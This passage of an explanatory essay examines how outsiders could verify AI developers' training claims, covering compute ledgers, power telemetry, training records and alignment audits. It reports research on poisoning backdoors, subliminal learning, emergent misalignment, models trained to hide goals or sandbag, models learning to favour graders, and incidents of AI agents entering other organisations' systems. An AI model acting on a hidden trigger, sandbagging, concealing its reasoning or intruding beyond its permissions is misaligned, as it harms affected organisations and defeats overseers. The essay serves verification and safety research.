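Until chips can keep trustworthy logs, a verifier has to infer what they are doing from signals such as power use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the company's whole cluster could use about 15 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, not counting cooling and other equipment. A second pretraining run would use about 3 gigawatt-hours. The verifier could detect that run from the power readings if the company had declared the GPUs idle, but might not if it had declared that they were serving customers, since that could use a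 similar amount of power. The small fine-tuning run would use less than 2 kilowatt-hours, too little to notice in the cluster's total.

GPUs already record their own power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Patterns in these readings, known as telemetry, can help separate training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, sampled the readings once a second and identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. That result assumes an honest operator, because the readings pass through software that the operator controls, and a dishonest one could alter them or replay old ones. Readings from probes that pick up a chip's electromagnetic emissions would be harder to fake, but they could also reveal details of the model's design.

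Scher and Thiergart expect classifying work by power use alone to be difficult when the opponent is a state. They suggest that temporary access to the operator's code might make it feasible, because the verifier could record the power use of known jobs on that hardware.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Text takes up very little space, so a group of 128 GPUs serving customers needs only a slow link to the outside. Groups that train a model together must exchange gradients. The gradient of the company's model fills about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and would take 64 seconds to send at 25 gigabits per second, while one pretraining step on the full cluster takes about 1.5 seconds. A limit on the links would therefore make ordinary large-scale training impractical while still letting the company serve customers, and inspectors could check the limit without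 seeing any code. It would not prevent the small fine-tuning run, which never leaves one server.

Network taps would give the verifier more detail by copying the data that chips exchange, so that trusted computers can compare it with the declared work. Baker and colleagues think some versions could be added to existing data centres, but the strongest need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Nobody has yet shown how to confirm from this traffic that a cluster did only the declared work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper aimed at agreements between rival states, focuses on equipment that governments could add quickly to existing data centres.

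### Training outside the ledger

Even a perfect ledger covers only the chips that a verifier knows about. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged in July 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi model on NVIDIA chips that were smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. If he is right, an inspection of Moonshot's declared data centres would not have found the run.

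Cloud providers could identify customers who rent more than a set amount of compute, much as banks must identify their clients. Regulators could also map large clusters from public statements, sales records and compulsory reports. The revoked US order required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, ten times the speed of the invented company's cluster. Satellite images and electricity data might reveal some unreported clusters. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than search for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a secret site can be hard to find. Inspectors could count the known chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips might show roughly where they are by how quickly they respond to servers in different parts of the world.

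Larger training runs generally produce better models, so a model that scores far better than expected for its declared compute may have had more training than its developer admitted. Erben and colleagues suggest using this comparison for spot checks. But a better training method also raises scores, and a developer can hide extra compute by training the model to do badly on tests.

Developers can spread training across many small sites, which are harder for inspectors to find than one large data centre. Each site keeps a copy of the model, trains it on its own share of the data and exchanges updates with the others over the internet. Researchers have found ways to make these exchanges smaller and less frequent. Splitting a run this way wastes some compute.

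The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development, found this gap in its own draft treaty. The draft required registration of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, and treated chips as one group if they shared a site, had links faster than 25 gigabits per second or worked together on a job. A network of small sites working together was already illegal, but each site could stay below the limit and deny any connection with the others. MIRI simulated such networks in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) and, based on the results, added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory per group, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that with this limit, a secret frontier-scale run would cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites.

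Such a network would then need tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians who might report it, and MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep the network secret. The estimate extrapolates from published experiments to much larger networks than anyone has tried. It also covers only frontier-scale training. A single site with 16 H100s could do the hidden fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens from the earlier sections in about 11 days at 40 per cent utilisation, and it would not have to register.

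### A published ledger

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has the most concrete plan for a ledger that companies could start now. Dean and Larsen, researchers at a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, want AI companies to slow the development of more capable models by moving compute to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. The ledger would give competitors and the public the evidence they need to check that a company had done so.

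The company first logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the time and the GPU-hours. For research jobs, it also records the owner, the code, the datasets and any jobs or AI agents the job started. For replies to customers, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the text will later go into training. It keeps the text unless the customer's agreement forbids this.

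The company then converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on an H100. AI systems and staff sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training better models, generating data, experimenting with new methods and any other job that improves capabilities, even if its main purpose is safety. Dean and Larsen admit they can't define this category precisely. Chips that are switched off, broken, held in reserve or newly installed count as idle.

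The company would publish a report of the resulting split, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any remaining discrepancies. A third-party auditor would verify it. The report would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute outside that category actually went to capabilities work, the sample would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one such project.

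In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company that has not slowed down uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 per cent for serving customers. After slowing down, it uses 19 per cent for capabilities research and 51 per cent for serving customers. Dean and Larsen would first put these reports in the safety documents that SB 53 requires, and later in financial statements or another channel with serious penalties for false reporting. They think the penalties would also make executives check their own company's figures more carefully.

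Dean and Larsen nevertheless consider the basic version "not sufficiently robust to verify an AI slowdown". A company under pressure to slow down would have strong reasons to look for loopholes in the logs, in how jobs are classified, and in the use of chips that belong to someone else. The last two worry them particularly because a company could exploit them without lying outright, by reading the definitions in its own favour. Dean and Larsen want companies to state in each report that they have not done this. Staff might also hide work from their own executives.

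Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that additional measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent, even against a company trying hard to cheat. They published the scheme in a hurry, and when they reposted it the next day they wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail".

### What a 6 per cent error can hide

If the 6 per cent is a share of a company's total compute, the error for the invented company is about 1.3 million GPU-hours over 90 days. The table compares this error with the three hidden runs, all at 40 per cent utilisation.

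| Hidden run | GPU-hours | Compared with the error |
|---|---|---|
| A second pretraining run | 4.2 million | 3 times larger |
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 4,200 | 300 times smaller |
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples | 2.5 | 500,000 times smaller |

The ledger would expose the second pretraining run unless the company shrank it to less than a third of its size, to about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so that it just fit within the error. The ledger would also show whether a company had made a cut as large as the one in Dean and Larsen's illustration, from 64 to 19 per cent, which is far larger than the error. It would be less reliable for enforcing an exact limit. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay by about a year the point at which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. With a 6-point error, a company that reported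 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent.

No plausible improvement in the ledger would reveal the two fine-tuning runs, because they are too small. Erben and colleagues report that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. At the same rate per GPU, the invented company would have one every five hours, or about 430 in 90 days. If each failure took an eight-GPU server offline for an hour, the company would lose about 3,500 GPU-hours. That is more than a thousand times what it would need to fine-tune its model on 6,000 examples.

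A verifier is more likely to find a small run by its effect on the weights than by the compute it used. The serving proofs and exact replays described in earlier sections can reveal that effect.

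## Judging alignment from a training record

Suppose the invented company's record passes every check described so far. Replays reproduce the recorded checkpoints, the declared data fit the weights, the compute ledger balances, and the model that answers customers is the recorded one. The verifier now knows a lot about how the company made the model, but it still needs an argument connecting that knowledge to the model's goals. Four such arguments are sound within limits. A clean record can rule out undeclared training and some planted data, confirm a claim about procedure, show that the company followed a recipe researchers have already studied, and help an auditor decide where to look for a flaw.

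### Planted data and undeclared training

Undeclared training is the simplest case. If someone had secretly fine-tuned the model to obey a hidden phrase, either a segment would fail to replay or the last recorded checkpoint would not match the deployed model. A verifier who has replayed or proved every step can rule out undeclared training, while one who replayed only a sample can rule out only large changes.

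Every replay will match the training record even if the declared data are flawed, because the company did train on those data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents containing a rare trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. With 100, the attack was unreliable. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its data, but the attack worked about as well on both.

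Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. They don't know whether it holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complicated behaviour. If it did hold for the invented company's model, an attacker would need to place 250 documents among 10 billion. An inspector reading documents at random would have to read about 119 million for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one. Software can search faster and would easily find gibberish, but it could miss poison written as ordinary prose. The company might not know about the poison, since an outsider could publish the pages and wait for the company to download them.

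Reading the training data may not help at all in judging a model's alignment if another model wrote the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this "student" named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before fine-tuning. In another experiment, the student trained on a misaligned teacher's filtered solutions to school maths problems. Nearly 10 per cent of its answers to unrelated open questions were misaligned, compared with under 1 per cent for students of ordinary teachers.

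The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, and Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Let Δₜ be the small change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher. The student starts from the same weights and takes one small training step to imitate the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. To a first approximation, if the training minimises squared error, the student's own change is

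Δₛ = η · Jᵀ J Δₜ

where η is the learning rate and J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. Multiplying the two changes together gives

Δₛ · Δₜ = η · ‖J Δₜ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. A list of numbers can therefore move the student towards a preference for owls. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because J for the student then has no particular relation to the teacher's change. The proof covers only one small step, but the experiments suggest the effect lasts through a whole fine-tuning run.

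The verifier can spot the risk in such data from the provenance log entry naming the model that generated it. If the invented company fine-tunes its model on text from an earlier version of the same model, the verifier should test the earlier version for flaws too. A log that listed the data only as "number sequences, filtered" would be accurate but would not help, because it would omit which model generated them.

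### Whether the graders saw the reasoning

The company claims that automated graders never saw the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Grading the reasoning could make it less reliable as evidence for anyone monitoring the model. If a grader sees a plan to cheat and lowers the score, the training update makes both the cheating and the written plan less likely. The model may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat without writing the plan down. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, lists four claims that developers must be able to make. The last is that monitors would detect any reasoning about subverting the developers, which requires the model to write that reasoning down.

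OpenAI presented its September text as early guidelines and called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The guidelines call for developers to hide the reasoning from graders, have people review training data, track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block a run. They also call for graders to penalise attempts to exploit flaws in a task. The text covers only reinforcement learning and leaves out how a company uses the finished model, as The Indian Express notes. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) called monitorability, which depends on the reasoning staying informative, "a core pillar of our safety cases".

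Two developers have reported accidentally exposing models' reasoning to graders. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, reviewed Anthropic's reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Graders saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this. A technical error then exposed the reasoning in a small number of attempts late in the training of Claude Opus 4.6. Another error exposed the reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed.

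The same post praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its graders from seeing the models' reasoning. OpenAI later built a system to detect when graders had seen it, scanned its past training runs, and found that this had happened with several recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the error only by searching its own training records, which the outsiders who had praised it could not check.

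A verifier with an authentic log of grader inputs could have found the larger errors with very little work. The table shows how many randomly chosen inputs it would have to read for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one containing the reasoning.

| Model | Share of attempts exposed | Inputs to read |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | about 8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 199 |
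| Claude Opus 4.6 (the separate, smaller error) | under 0.01% | 30,000 or more |

Redwood Research thinks that reading 100 random inputs would probably have caught the 8 per cent error, provided the reader knew that the reasoning should not be there. Someone could have noticed the problem in a few hours, and one person might have needed a couple of weeks to build a process for catching it before training. The smallest error could still have affected behaviour because it came near the end of training, so Redwood suggests concentrating some checks there.

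Redwood also describes a test that needs no reading. The verifier replaces the reasoning in some logged attempts with different text, leaves everything else unchanged, and runs the scoring code again. If the scores change by more than the grader's usual variation, the reasoning is reaching the grader. This is a sharper test than regrading the logged inputs and comparing scores. It assumes that the recorded code is the code that ran, which attestation can support.

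The effect of a small exposure is hard to judge. OpenAI argued that its accident did little harm, because access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and a standard measure of monitorability stayed about constant. It also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and found the same monitorability. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said this evidence reduced its concern about releasing the models by about 80 per cent. It thought there was perhaps a 3 per cent chance that the error had taught the models to stop mentioning things like power-seeking goals.

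The remaining worry is rare events. Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 affected attempts the model wrote that it wanted power, and the grader marked down only those. That would be about 15 attempts in a million across GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning, too few to noticeably change an average score. But a frontier run is so large that this may still be more training pressure than most published experiments have applied. OpenAI ran experiments on how much grading of this kind it takes to change a model's reasoning, and all but one used more affected samples than the released models' training did. However, they measured properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and the habit of mentioning misaligned goals might change faster or slower. With a complete log, a verifier could search the affected attempts for statements about the model's goals, check how the grader scored them,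 and see whether they became rarer during the run.

Even if no grader ever saw the reasoning, other parts of training can make it less informative. Redwood notes that training on a model's final answers can change how it reasons, and that developers sometimes train new models on text written by older ones, which may pass on bad habits. It suspects that this indirect pressure matters more for Anthropic's models than the accidents do, partly because the models sometimes reason in the final answer, where graders see it. OpenAI found that better pretraining and some architecture changes make a model better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can also make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability and expects more capable models to be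 harder to monitor. A verifier with a clean log of grader inputs therefore still has to test whether the reasoning is informative.

### A recipe that someone has already studied

A developer may argue that its model is safe because the developer followed a recipe that others have tested. Suppose researchers publish a fine-tuning dataset and method and find that the resulting models behave well, and a company says it used the same dataset and method. A verifier can confirm this from the training record and, if the match is close enough, apply the published results to the company's model.

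Small differences in training data can greatly affect a model's alignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security hole. On eight open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. When the team kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a computer security class, the model did not become broadly misaligned, so a training record that listed only the answers would miss the difference between the two datasets.

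The starting model also matters. The same fine-tuning had a weaker effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, which gave misaligned answers about 5 per cent of the time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, measured activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it reads a text. They could predict how aligned a model's answers would be after fine-tuning from the activations that the test questions produced beforehand. Changing the learning schedule produced no strong runs that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned. This suggests that a verifier comparing two recipes should care more about the starting weights and the full text of the examples than about the schedule. The evidence comes from one study of narrow fine-tuning, and the balance could differ in a long reinforcement learning run.

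Two training runs that differ only in their random seed still produce different models. If the recipe is short, researchers can repeat it and see how much the results vary. Fine-tuning the invented company's model on 6,000 examples takes only a few GPU-hours, so 20 repetitions with different seeds would be easy. If all 20 models passed, the researchers could say with 95 per cent confidence that the recipe produces the flaw in fewer than 14 per cent of runs. Getting that figure below 1 per cent would take about 300 clean runs. Nobody can do this for a full pretraining run, so the approach works best for the last, short stages of training, when the researchers have access to the starting model.

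It also depends on tests that would have detected the flaw. Betley and colleagues trained another version of their model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. Its answers to ordinary questions were almost always fine, but it became misaligned when the questions contained the trigger. If the studied models had such a trigger and nobody knew to look for it, the developer who copied the recipe would get the same flaw and the same good test results.

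### Where an auditor should look

The record can also help someone search for a flaw directly. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describes the best-known experiment on this. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal: to get high scores from the reward models used in reinforcement learning, even when users would not want the result. They first trained it on made-up documents describing about 50 biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases. It also exploited some of the biases left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general goal rather than a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the goal.

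Four teams tried to find the model's goal without being told what it was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using methods that included searching the data and examining features inside the network. The fourth team could only send messages to the model, and it failed.

The result is encouraging for training records, but four teams are a very small sample. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped. The data also included documents that openly described the reward models' biases, which were easy to find with a keyword search. A flaw that came from subliminal learning would leave no such text in the data.

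The survey *AI Deception* (2025) calls this kind of search training data analysis. Auditors use keyword search, search by meaning and clustering to trace a suspicious behaviour to its possible origin in the data. The record makes this more reliable because the auditor knows the company did not remove the relevant documents before handing over the data.

Checkpoints can also help an auditor find when a behavior began. Suppose the invented company's finished model has a strange habit that the earliest checkpoint lacks. If the habit appeared once and stayed, the auditor can test the middle checkpoint, keep the half of the run where the change happened, and repeat. With 10,000 checkpoints, 14 tests would narrow the search to a segment of 100 steps and about a million documents, a ten-thousandth of the data. The search would be much less useful if the habit grew gradually, or if pretraining data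 made the model prone to a habit that appeared only after fine-tuning.

OpenAI's outside assessors will try something similar. According to thezvi, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, will study misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and will be able to sample checkpoints, training attempts and records from the misalignment monitors. Apollo Research will also receive records of interventions that staff made during training. These could be especially useful because, if staff added training partway through a run to suppress a behaviour, an auditor would want to know whether the behaviour had gone or the model had only stopped showing it in tests.

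How a developer trained a model also affects how confident an auditor should be after finding nothing. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to make 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. For each behaviour, they trained some models on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 made-up documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The first showed the model only good examples of evasive answers, while the second, stricter method also penalised answers that gave the behaviour away.

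An automated investigator, run by another language model, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best tool, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, raised the success rate to 58 per cent. For models trained on documents, it succeeded 87 per cent of the time after the weaker training against confession and 83 per cent after the stricter. For models trained on demonstrations, it helped only modestly, and the advantage mostly vanished after the stricter training. Tools that read the model's internal activations helped with the easiest group but made little difference for models trained on demonstrations.

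The investigators in *AuditBench* did not see the training data, so the study doesn't measure how much a record would help them find a behaviour, but it does show why a record would be useful. An auditor who finds nothing wrong can draw a fairly strong conclusion if the record shows that the model was last trained on documents, but a much weaker one if it shows thousands of chat demonstrations followed by training on how to answer awkward questions.

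Other tests of auditing have been less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and they did not win the game. Several techniques looked promising when the researchers tried them afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were underperforming. They caution that these results are not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked during the game. With ten models and one team of auditors, they also could not estimate how often an audit would succeed.

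### From the recipe to the goals

The main objection to judging alignment from a training record is that no known theory predicts a model's goals from how it was trained. A chemist who knows the ingredients and the temperature can often predict the product, but researchers who know every token, setting and score in a training run still can't predict what goals the model will pursue in situations that training did not include. Even a perfect record would therefore show very little about alignment.

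Emergent misalignment is good evidence for the objection. Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples contained only insecure code, and none recommended enslaving anyone. More than a year later, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still calls it an open question why narrow fine-tuning generalises so broadly. Researchers have offered competing explanations, but nobody can test them against one another because each rests on different code, data, models and training methods. The kind of misalignment also depends on the data. The 2026 paper cites an earlier finding that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to give harmful recommendations.

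In reinforcement learning, outsiders also can't always tell from a model's scores which goal it has learned. Suppose one model tries to do what users want, and another tries to get high scores. Both behave well and earn the same score on every task that the grader judges correctly. They behave differently only on tasks that the grader judges wrongly, or after training, when nobody is scoring. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a model learns a goal that fits the training tasks but differs from the intended one elsewhere. The online guide *Safety Cases* lists this among the problems that any argument for safety based on training incentives must solve. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI which found that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues.

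This limits what the claim "Training did not incentivize subversion" can establish. A verifier can check part of it by searching the log for attempts in which the model tampered with a test or hid something, and checking whether they earned low scores. If some earned high scores, the claim is false and the verifier has found a likely cause of bad behaviour. If none did, the company did not reward any subversion the verifier could recognise. A model might still learn to subvert its developers from data that look unrelated, as the insecure-code models did.

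A training record can still rule out some explanations for a model's behaviour, even without a theory of the others. Similarly, a doctor who can't predict who will get a disease can use a blood test to rule out one of its causes. If the invented company's model later does something alarming, an investigator with a fully checked record doesn't need to spend months checking whether an employee secretly fine-tuned it. The investigator can repeat the last stages of training with parts of the data removed and see whether the behaviour still appears.

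Checked records would also help researchers find the missing theory. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in the same way, and compares each harmful training set with an otherwise similar harmless one. Zhang and colleagues' prediction from a model's activations before fine-tuning is a small step towards forecasting what a recipe will do. Both kinds of research depend on knowing exactly what went into each model, which outsiders rarely know about the models people use. For now, though, the objection is largely right. The reply shows that records are useful, but not how to infer a model's goals from its training recipe.

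### How far a clean record moves the odds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Before seeing the record, the verifier thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that someone planted a flaw in the model, a 20 per cent chance that a flaw arose from ordinary training, and a 75 per cent chance that the model has neither kind of flaw. A clean record is equally likely in the last two cases, since the company would have followed its declared recipe in both. It is a tenth as likely if someone planted a flaw, because most ways of planting one would fail a check.

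To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each starting chance by how likely the clean record is under that explanation, then divide each product by their total so that the results add up to 100 per cent. The total here is 0.5 + 20 + 75 = 95.5.

| Explanation | Before | Relative chance of a clean record | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | 5% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Flaw from ordinary training | 20% | 1 | 20 | 20.9% |
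| Neither | 75% | 1 | 75 | 78.5% |

The chance of a planted flaw falls by nine tenths, but the chance of any flaw falls only from 25 per cent to about 21.5 per cent. Better checks would hardly change this, because even if a clean record completely ruled out a planted flaw, the chance of any flaw would still be 21.1 per cent. The chance of a flaw from ordinary training rises slightly, because ruling out one possibility makes the others a little more likely.

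The verifier's starting probabilities matter more than the quality of the checks. If the developer were a state that the verifier strongly distrusted, the verifier might start with a 25 per cent chance of a planted flaw, a 20 per cent chance of an ordinary one and a 55 per cent chance of neither. A clean record would then cut the chance of some flaw from 45 to 29 per cent. Records are therefore most useful when the verifier mainly worries about sabotage or deceit by the developer, and least useful when it trusts the developer but not the training methods.

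A failed check would change the verifier's view much more. Suppose 95 per cent of honest developers produce a clean record and the rest fail because of mistakes. With the original starting numbers, a failure raises the chance of a planted flaw from 5 to about 49 per cent, and the chance of a flaw of any kind from 25 to about 60 per cent.

To reduce the 20.9 per cent, the verifier has to test the model itself. Suppose the record is clean, an audit finds nothing, and such audits never raise false alarms. If the audit finds flaws 35.5 per cent of the time, as the *AuditBench* investigator did with ordinary chat, the chance of some flaw falls from 21.5 to about 15 per cent. If it finds them 87 per cent of the time, as the best tool did on the easiest models, the chance falls to about 3.5 per cent. The same strong audit without any record would leave about 4.3 per cent, so the record directly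 lowers the chance only slightly. These figures are optimistic, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours that their investigator found, and a flaw that nobody planted may be harder to recognise. The record would still help the verifier judge which success rate is closer to the truth, because it shows how the company trained the model.

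## What only the developer can supply

Nearly every check described so far depends on something the invented company hands over. The table shows what the company would have to supply to support each of its five claims, who else has relevant evidence, and what only the company can provide.

| Claim | What the developer must hand over | Who else has evidence | What has no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
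| Compute | Number of parameters and tokens, GPU-hours, utilisation | Cloud providers, power companies, chip makers | The model's design and the size of its dataset |
| Data | Documents or their hashes, their sources and order, checkpoints | Data sellers, website owners, operators of models that wrote synthetic text | The complete list, and the checkpoints that link it to the weights |
| Procedure | Training code, settings, sampled answers, grader inputs, keys to any encrypted logs | Staff, whistleblowers, secure chips if the developer used them during the run | The grader inputs |
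| No other training | A full list of clusters, and a log of jobs with honest labels | Chip makers, cloud providers, power companies, inspectors, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers | The purpose of each job |
| Identity | A commitment to the weights, and proofs for sampled replies | The cloud provider, if it runs the servers | The weights |

Outsiders have the best evidence when the developer's work affects their own systems. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Anthropic then searched more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs, which only Anthropic could have done, and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

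Some evidence exists only if the developer kept it during the run. If the invented company did not log what its graders received, it could recreate those inputs later only with the exact weights and random seeds behind every answer. A regulator's order after the run would then come too late, so the verifier and the company have to agree on logging before training starts. The company also needs to plan for its encryption keys, because if it encrypts its logs and loses the key, the hashes show only that some file existed. It could give a copy of the key to a third party, or split the key between two third parties so that neither can read the logs alone.

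Honest labels are the hardest to replace. Suppose the ledger shows that the company's model wrote 50 billion tokens in a week. The power company can confirm that the GPUs were in use, and an inspector may be able to confirm which model they ran. But the computation is much the same whether the text went to customers or into the next model's training data. The verifier could look for the text in that later dataset, but the company would have to hand that over too.

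A verifier will often need staff to explain the files. The log might show that one dataset replaced another halfway through the run, and only the engineer who made the change may know why. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper suggests arranging interviews with insiders in advance, alongside whistleblower programmes. The United Nations paper treats whistleblower protection as a way for employees to credibly confirm their employer's claims, so insiders can help an honest company too. But few employees know about every part of a run, so the person who downloaded pirated books may know nothing about the graders.

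### Why developers refuse access

The weights are the most sensitive item. The invented company's model takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, and anyone with a copy could use it without repeating the 4.2 million GPU-hours of pretraining. Every extra person or computer with access makes theft easier. The training code and settings could help a rival train its own model more efficiently, and disclosing the data could lead to lawsuits.

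CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, raised a similar objection in April 2026. It told the European Commission that the Commission's draft rules on evaluating models allowed "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate access", and asked for safeguards to protect the models' integrity and security. Such worries are reasonable, but a developer could also cite them to hide pirated books or careless grading, and an outsider cannot tell which motive is behind a refusal.

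Developers might agree more readily if nobody outside the company had to read the records. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Koen van der Veen of OpenMined described audits in which the developer does not share its model and the auditor does not share its test questions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its papers for ICML, a machine learning conference, describes Scher's study of more than 20 ways states could verify limits on AI research, including international search warrants and reviews of training code. He sees potential in automated reviews that preserve privacy. A program could, for example, read the invented company's code and report only whether it broke a rule. Both sides would still have to trust the computer that ran the program.

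### A data centre that both sides trust

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a place to run such checks. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. In one scheme, countries install simple hardware in their data centres that is used only for verification. They also build a data centre that all sides have verified, whose computers can check sensitive records without revealing them.

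For the invented company, the hardware could record hashes of the data entering and leaving its servers. The verifier would later pick segments at random, and the company would send the checkpoints and data for those segments to the shared centre. The centre would repeat the training and release only "match" or "no match". The checkpoints for the 294 segments in the earlier example total about 0.7 PB and would take six and a half days to send at 10 gigabits per second. Repeating the training on 100 GPUs would take about 50 days at 40 per cent utilisation, so a modest centre could check a run of this size in about two months.

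It is harder to convince both sides that the centre's machines work as intended. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Confidential computing already provides such tools for less sensitive work at a limited scale, but extremely sensitive work would need serious investment in data centre security.

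*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a design in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. Both need to trust only analog components, which they can inspect. The developer commits to evidence of its work but keeps the evidence. The verifier can later demand a random part of it. The developer then enters that part into a secure environment, which produces an answer in an agreed format. Repeated calculations and physical monitoring protect the network taps and the secure environment from tampering. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the repeated calculations if they become practical.

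*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which presents the same design, says the system should make cheating either very likely to fail or too small to matter, without making the monitored site less secure. That standard is sensible for a limit on large training runs, but a system that met it would still miss the tiny fine-tuning run on 6,000 examples.

Memory tests could help check chips that the company calls idle. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND proposed using such tests to establish what a data centre is doing. The verifier fills a chip's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at short notice. A chip that returns them promptly has no room left for a model. At 80 gigabytes per GPU, the verifier would need 800 terabytes of random data to fill the invented company's whole cluster. Such a test might work without new hardware, but it would not show what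 the chips did while they were working.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a magazine about defence and foreign policy, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Inspections also gave each side a chance to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

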